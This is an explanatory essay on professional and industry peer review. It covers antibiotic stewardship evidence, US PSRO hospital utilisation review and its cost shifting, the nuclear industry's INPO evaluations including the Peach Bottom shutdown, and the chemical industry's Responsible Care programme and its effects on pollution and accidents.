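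Restricting a drug such as colistin protects future patients, including people the prescribing doctor will never meet. It also means the doctor doesn't have to estimate how much one more prescription would add to resistance, which nobody can do reliably, because the hospital already considered that harm when it restricted the drug.

### Evidence on prescribing and on resistance

There is strong evidence that these programmes change prescribing. Davey and colleagues examined 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials, in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In the trials that measured compliance with prescribing policy, 58% of patients received treatment in line with the policy when their hospital tried to improve prescribing, compared with 43% otherwise. Treatment lasted about nine days instead of 11, and 11% of patients died in each group.

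Davey and colleagues concluded that hospitals can probably reduce antibiotic use without causing more deaths. This finding matters most to the patients under review, because they would bear the risk if a team cut treatment too far. Davey and colleagues also found weak evidence that strict restrictions delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and other doctors.

None of those results measures the benefit to other people, and Davey and colleagues considered the evidence on resistant infections too weak to show whether there is one.

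A second 2017 review, Baur and colleagues' *Antibiotic stewardship and horizontal infection control are more effective than screening, isolation*, was more encouraging. It combined 32 studies covering more than nine million patient-days. Its figures for resistant bacteria include people who carried the bacteria without being ill.

| Bacteria | Change after a stewardship programme |
|---|---|
| Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*, resistant to several drugs | 51% fewer cases |
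| MRSA, a resistant form of a common skin bacterium | 37% fewer cases |
| *C. difficile* | 32% fewer cases |
| Enterococci, a kind of gut bacteria, resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin | No effect found, possibly because there were few studies |

These reductions are large, but stewardship may not have caused all of them. A hospital may start a programme when infections are unusually high and would probably fall anyway, or it may improve hygiene at the same time. Baur and colleagues found larger reductions when hospitals combined stewardship with infection control, especially hand-washing.

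Newer reviews have found similar weaknesses in the research. *Antibiotic stewardship interventions in hospitals in low-and middle-income countries* (Van Dijck, Vlieghe and Cox, 2018) judged 24 of 27 studies to have a medium or high risk of bias. *Interventions to improve the review of antibiotic therapy in acute care hospitals* (Matuluko, Macdonald and colleagues, 2020) found 14 studies of efforts to get doctors to review antibiotics on time. Eleven were single-site studies, and 13 tested several measures at once, which makes it hard to tell which measure worked.

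### Compulsory programmes and antibiotics outside the hospital

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the core elements of a hospital antibiotic stewardship programme in 2014. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, made stewardship a requirement in January 2017. In March 2020 the federal government made it a condition for hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Neither rule set a maximum level of resistant infection.

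Hospitals also have their own reasons to run a programme. When resistant bacteria spread from one patient to another on the same ward, the hospital has to treat both, so it bears a harm that is external to the first patient and doctor. This incentive is weaker when a patient goes home and spreads the bacteria there.

A hospital team has no authority over family doctors, who can run their own programmes. *Measuring Antibiotic Stewardship Programmes and Initiatives* describes a review of 35 studies in which pharmacists helped improve family doctors' prescribing. The review measured how often doctors prescribed antibiotics and whether they followed guidelines, but not whether resistance fell.

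The hospital has even less control over farms. Farmers give antibiotics to animals, and resistant bacteria can reach people through food, water or direct contact. A hospital could therefore prescribe perfectly and still admit patients with infections that its drugs cannot cure.

### How local physicians reviewed hospital stays

The American reviews of the 1970s began as an attempt to control public spending. Medicare and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, started in the mid-1960s and soon cost far more than expected. Hospitals already had to run committees to check whether care was necessary, but Congress found the committees ineffective. A state medical society said they worked well where beds were scarce but were often "token" elsewhere, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Proposed Phaseout of PSRO's and Utilization Review Requirements* (1981). Insurers also checked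 claims, and doctors resented having "insurance company clerks" question their judgement.

In 1972, Congress gave the job to local doctors by creating Professional Standards Review Organizations (PSROs). The government divided the country into about 200 areas, each of which could have one PSRO. By 1980, about half of the eligible doctors had joined one.

A typical review had four steps:

1. Within about a day of a patient's admission, a nurse or another trained reviewer checked whether the patient needed to be in hospital and set a date for the next check.
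2. The reviewer passed doubtful cases to a physician, the only person who could reject an admission or a longer stay.
3. If the physician rejected it, Medicare stopped paying after a grace period of one to three days.
4. The patient, the patient's doctor or the hospital could appeal.

In June 1979, 78% of the hospitals under review conducted the reviews themselves under contract to their PSRO. Ginsburg and Koretz (1979), in *The Effect of PSROs on Health Care Costs*, reported the criticism that hospital employees were not independent enough to conduct the reviews thoroughly.

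PSROs were responsible only for patients in federal programmes. They had no authority over privately paid care unless an insurer hired them to review it, according to GAO's *Questions About the Cost-Benefit Analyses of the Professional Standards Review Organization Program* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors. But private patients used the same hospitals, so the reviews could affect their bills.

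### An invented example of cost shifting

A hospital provides 10,000 days of care a year, 4,000 to Medicare patients and 6,000 to private patients. It spends $600,000 on fixed costs, such as buildings and permanent staff, and $40 on food and supplies for each day of care. Medicare and the private patients split the total cost in proportion to the days they use. Physicians then review the Medicare patients and reduce their days by 10%.

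| | Before review | After review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare days | 4,000 | 3,600 | −400 |
| Private days | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Fixed costs | $600,000 | $600,000 | 0 |
| Other costs, at $40 a day | $400,000 | $384,000 | −$16,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $984,000 | −$16,000 |
| Cost per day | $100 | $102.50 | +$2.50 |
| Medicare pays | $400,000 | $369,000 | −$31,000 |
| Private patients pay | $600,000 | $615,000 | +$15,000 |

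Medicare saves $31,000, but the hospital spends only $16,000 less. Private patients pay the other $15,000, although their care hasn't changed.

If the review costs the government $25,000, the government still saves a net $6,000. Society as a whole loses $9,000, because the review saves only $16,000 in hospital costs.

The physicians could make every medical decision correctly and still cause this shift. It would not appear in any patient's record, so to find it, someone would have to add up what everyone paid rather than review individual cases more carefully.

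### Two government estimates of the savings

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses policy for Congress, did add up what everyone paid. Its results differed sharply from those of the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the agency that ran Medicare. Both agencies statistically compared areas with active PSROs to areas that did not yet have them.

In 1979, Ginsburg and Koretz estimated for CBO that the reviews had reduced Medicare patients' hospital days by about 2%. They also estimated that the reviews saved about 30% less than they cost, whereas HCFA had found that the reviews saved 10% more than they cost.

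CBO repeated the analysis with 1978 data. *The Impact of PSROs on Health-Care Costs* (Koretz, 1981) found that the reviews reduced Medicare hospital days by 1.5%, close to HCFA's estimate of 1.7%. The agencies still disagreed about how much money the reviews saved. HCFA estimated that each dollar spent on review saved $1.27.

Koretz showed that the answer depended on whose savings one counted, and on whether one counted the full cost of PSRO review or only its extra cost over the old hospital committees. He estimated that the committees had cost about half as much as PSRO review. The figures below are his estimates for Medicare.

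| Savings counted | Saved per dollar of the full cost of review | Saved per dollar of the extra cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending | $0.90 | $1.20 |
| Spending by society as a whole | $0.40 | $0.80 |

Cost shifting was the main reason for the disagreement. HCFA counted every dollar that Medicare no longer paid, including those that other patients now had to pay. When Koretz removed those shifted costs, HCFA's estimate fell by 55%, from $1.27 to about $0.57. Three smaller corrections brought it down to $0.40. One was made because PSROs mostly shortened stays, and the last days of a stay are usually cheaper than the first.

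Ginsburg and Koretz had found a contradiction in HCFA's earlier evaluation, which assumed that all hospital costs were fixed. If that were true, fewer patient days could not reduce a hospital's spending. In the invented example, Medicare would save $25,000 and private patients would pay $25,000 more.

One argument for HCFA's method is that Congress wanted to control federal spending, and an agency can reasonably measure the effect on its own budget. GAO concluded that it might be appropriate for an evaluation to count costs to patients whom PSROs had no power to review. Koretz accepted that shifting costs could be a legitimate aim but thought PSROs did it inefficiently. Even on his most favourable estimate, each dollar of net federal savings added about a dollar to the country's total health spending.

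HCFA's figure is a poor guide to whether the reviews were worth having because it leaves out what private patients and their insurers paid. With those payments included, the apparent gain was probably a loss.

The loss might have disappeared over time. If the hospital in the example eventually cut its fixed costs in line with the fall in patient-days, its total costs would drop by $40,000 and private patients would again pay $600,000. Koretz calculated that long-term savings to society could at best roughly equal the full cost of the reviews. But PSROs reduced hospitals' total patient-days by only about 0.5%, and he doubted that managers would soon notice such a small change.

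All these estimates are uncertain. Chance alone would produce an effect as large as the one Koretz found about one time in ten. Medicare days fell by 4.8% in the Northeast but appeared to rise by 1.9% in the South, and he could not explain the difference. Local doctors had decided whether to start a PSRO early, so areas with and without one may have differed in other ways.

Neither agency measured every effect on patients and their families. For example, a patient who went home early might need a relative to miss work, and another might avoid an unnecessary operation. CBO also left out PSROs' separate work on quality of care, which might have justified some of the programme's cost.

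### Why Congress replaced the programme

In March 1981, the Reagan administration proposed ending federal support for PSROs by the end of 1983. It expected competition between health care providers to control costs instead. Carolyne Davis, the head of HCFA, told senators that the programme was only marginally worth its cost and cited CBO's finding that it cost society more than it saved. Some PSROs had little or no effect, and officials said the better ones had strong support from local doctors.

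Senator David Durenberger favoured competition but called relying on it to arrive by 1983 "a lot of bunk". GAO also opposed abolishing the programme without a better alternative, noting that PSROs cost only about 0.6% of what the federal government spent on hospital care under Medicare and Medicaid. The studies had compared PSROs with the old hospital committees, but the administration wanted to abolish the requirement for those too, and nobody knew what would happen with neither in place. Doctors might also have avoided unnecessary admissions because they expected a review, an effect GAO thought nobody could measure.

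Senator Max Baucus argued that the cost shift was a reason to review private patients as well. The example supports him, because no costs would shift between Medicare and private patients if private days also fell by 10%. The hospital would spend $40,000 less, Medicare would pay $16,000 less and private patients would pay $24,000 less. However, the additional reviews would also cost money.

By February 1979, 49 PSROs were already reviewing privately paid care, for clients that included the manufacturers John Deere and Caterpillar. One employer reported that its members' hospital days in one area had fallen by 30% in two years, and considered PSRO review the most important cause. It had made other changes at the same time, so the figure is weak evidence that the reviews caused the drop.

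Congress replaced PSROs in 1982 with Peer Review Organizations, which usually covered a whole state and worked under contracts with specific goals. Physicians still made the medical judgements. In October 1983, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each case, based mainly on the diagnosis, instead of reimbursing their costs. A hospital that kept a Medicare patient too long now bore most of the extra cost, so reviewers had more reason to check whether hospitals were sending patients home too soon.

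## Peer review in the nuclear and chemical industries

The American nuclear industry set up a scheme to regulate itself after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the American chemical industry did the same after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. The nuclear industry sends evaluators, including employees of other power companies, into every plant. The chemical industry let companies assess themselves until 2005, when it began requiring outside certification. Researchers have found signs that the chemical scheme reduced accidents, but not that it reduced pollution.

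### Costs that return to the industry and costs that do not

One company's accident can hurt its competitors. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) reports that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island lowered the share prices of electric utilities in general, and that after Bhopal some insurers became reluctant to cover even harmless chemical operations. These costs fall outside the company that had the accident but within its industry.

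Other harms affect only outsiders. If a factory's fumes make its neighbours ill and nobody traces the illness to the factory, no chemical company loses anything.

The difference determines which precautions an industry will take out of self-interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could spend $10 million to prevent an accident that would cost it $4 million, its competitors $16 million in lost trust and the plant's neighbours $5 million. The company would not pay for this on its own, but the industry would avoid $20 million in losses, so its members have good reason to agree that everyone must take the precaution.

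Now suppose a $10 million filter would prevent $25 million of harm to the neighbours' health, and the industry would bear only $1 million of that harm, through fines and bad publicity. The total harm is the same as before, but even a perfectly organised industry would have no financial reason to require the filter.

### How the nuclear industry evaluates its plants

The utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its founding chairman said that an event at one plant would affect all the others, so that each company licensed to run a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee".

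INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. In January 1988, however, Austin (1988), the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a letter and internal papers about INPO's evaluations of one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The evaluations went roughly like this:

1. INPO's staff visited the plant with "peer evaluators" from the industry. They watched people at work and compared what they saw with written objectives for operations, maintenance and protection from radiation.
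2. They wrote down their findings and recommendations, and noted which problems they had raised on earlier visits.
3. They presented the findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting.
4. INPO gave the plant an overall rating, which its president discussed with the chief executive in private. The lowest rating was 5.
5. INPO returned to a badly rated plant sooner than usual, and sometimes sent a small team to check progress in between.

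INPO also shows chief executives how one another's plants have scored at private meetings, so a poor rating is embarrassing even though the public never sees it. A poor rating can also make insurance more expensive. The utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required INPO to send it every evaluation report as a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric. The insurer could then charge more to cover a badly run plant, even if the plant had not had an accident.

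Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes and for INPO to be blunt. But it also keeps the findings from the people who would suffer most from an accident. In early 1986, Peach Bottom's neighbours had no way of knowing that the industry's own evaluators had given the plant their lowest rating.

### Peach Bottom

Most of the dates below come from Austin's papers. The NRC recorded the fine, and Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, gives the date of Austin's resignation.

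| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance, and then warns the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO's evaluation leads to the lowest rating, 5 |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 over operators' errors |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO's evaluation leads to another 5 |
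| 11 January 1988 | INPO's president, Zack Pate, writes to the company's board |
| 3 February 1988 | Austin resigns |

The NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on shift. It learned this from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing improved.

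The company's own interviews later produced more serious allegations that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights in the control room, and that everyone in the room had once been asleep at the same time. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's supervision and standards, but it had raised the plant's rating only a few months before the shutdown. Operators may behave better when they expect visitors.

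After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric blamed Peach Bottom and pointed out that Limerick, its other nuclear plant, was doing well. INPO replied that new plants usually did well because utilities assigned their best people to them. It thought the problem was at head office, where managers had played down bad news for years. In effect, INPO extended its review from one plant to the whole company. In August 1987, it told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that the improvements would probably not last.

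In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". INPO asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues", and resigned five days later. The NRC later imposed a civil penalty that was then the largest ever for a utility (NRC 1988).

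INPO therefore had considerable influence over who ran the company, but only after the plant was shut and others could read its criticism. In the 27 months between INPO's first serious warning and the shutdown, private pressure did not bring lasting change. INPO could not close the plant itself, but it could have taken its concerns to the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then shut one of the two plants.

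INPO also criticised Philadelphia Electric's plan to add several layers of independent checks, which it feared would weaken the authority of ordinary managers. It thought the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators' behaviour worse, because the operators resented them. But those engineers were also the people who exposed the problem, which gives some support to proposals to put outside evaluators inside AI developers.

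### Why falling shutdowns do not prove INPO's effect

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The plants' record partly supports this account, since unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979.

INPO may deserve only part of the credit for this. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the government also responded to the accident with more regulation and tougher enforcement. Operators also gained experience, and utilities had their own financial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

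Researchers would normally try to separate these causes by comparing members with non-members, but that is hardly possible here. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* explains that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at the same time. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on companies, but they cannot show how many shutdowns or accidents it prevented.

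Whatever its effect on accidents, INPO was not set up to deal with every harm from nuclear power. Its evaluators at Peach Bottom criticised how staff handled leaks into the plant's radioactive waste system, but even a perfectly run reactor produces spent fuel that will be dangerous for thousands of years.

### Responsible Care

The leak from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes appear in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

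The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to follow six codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, employees' health, transport, products and relations with the local community. Together, the codes listed more than 100 management practices.

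The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

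### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme owned about a third of the facilities. For each facility, King and Lenox added up releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that one pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

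Members of Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. They had also started out dirtier for their size and type of business. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at that trend might have credited the program with a great success. This is a good reason to be cautious about the trend in nuclear shutdowns.

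Companies that joined the programme may have differed from those that didn't. If companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. King and Lenox tried to account for this by checking whether companies changed after joining or leaving, and found no significant effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that too few companies had joined or left for this check to show much.

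They used a different method. For example, if political pressure in New Jersey made Dow Chemical more willing to join, its Louisiana plant would also come under membership, although nobody in Louisiana had applied any pressure. A change in pollution there would more probably be due to membership. This method works only if Dow does not copy cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, because that would reduce pollution there regardless of membership.

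*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the final version of the study, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with an equivalent plant whose owner had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

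King and Lenox had suggested a possible explanation for the increase in pollution, which is that membership made careless companies look like careful ones, so regulators, campaigners and customers put less pressure on them. The size of the increase depends on the method, and an earlier version of the study found a smaller one. But neither research team found that the programme reduced pollution.

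### Accidents and share prices

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which paired members' plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of only 0.66. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the estimates differ so much, but both are reductions.

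The two kinds of outside cost could explain the contrast. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, whereas a steady release of fumes usually does not. Members therefore had much more reason to prevent one another's accidents than one another's routine pollution. Accidents may also have been cheaper to prevent.

Barnett and King measured how much of an accident's cost fell on the industry. They examined the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations over the five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000.

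| Period | Effect of an average accident on other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | Shares fell about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | Shares fell about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The improvement came when the accident was at a member's plant, and it helped other companies whether or not they were members. Barnett and King thought the main reason was better communication, such as the thousands of plant tours members gave and the quick joint response to accidents they prepared. Barnett and King found no good evidence that the change came from investors gradually forgetting Bhopal.

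This protected the industry, but not necessarily the people near its plants. Plant tours can reassure residents without making an explosion less likely. They might even weaken companies' incentive to police one another, because a competitor's accident now harms them less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's results suggest that this did not happen, or at least that other parts of the programme outweighed it.

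### Outside certification

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had begun to change the programme by 2002, when it told critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside checks on security. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

This answered one of the main criticisms. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King wrote that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also cited a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to reform Responsible Care.

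The evidence so far is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

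One likely reason is that certifiers looked mainly at how companies managed safety and pollution. A company with a well-documented system for setting targets could set an easy target and pass.

### Which conditions differed

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly every company that ran a nuclear plant | 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies in 1996 |
| Competition between members | Limited by government regulation of electricity | Strong |
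| Who checked | INPO's staff and peers from the industry | The company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 |
| Who saw the results | The company, other chief executives and the insurer | The association, which received each company's assessment of itself |
| Penalty for poor results | Embarrassment, possibly higher premiums, and a report to the board or regulator | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 |
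| Regulator | Could shut a plant | Enforced pollution and safety laws, but not the codes |

King and Lenox thought INPO's advantages were its small membership, the weak competition among its members and, above all, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports the last point, since the company changed its leadership only after the NRC acted.

When campaigners asked for further public hearings on Peach Bottom's problems, the regulator, the NRC, declined, partly because INPO's report had already covered them. The two organisations have remained close, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019). Their closeness helps INPO's warnings reach a body with the power to act on them, but a regulator that relies on the industry's own reviewers may be slower to notice what those reviewers miss.

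Two schemes are too few to show which condition mattered most, especially as nobody has measured INPO's effect properly. Comparing results within Responsible Care is more informative. It had the same members, weak penalties and lack of outside checks for accidents as for pollution, yet only accidents appear to have fallen. Whether the harm came back to the industry therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, even without strong sanctions.

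A government can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. When it was unclear which companies had filled America's toxic waste dumps, the government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. The fee gave the industry a reason to care about its waste, but gave each company little reason to reduce its own, since it would pay for everyone else's anyway. A charge based on each company's own emissions would work better. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay for the full $25 million of harm would buy the $10 million filter without pressure from its peers.
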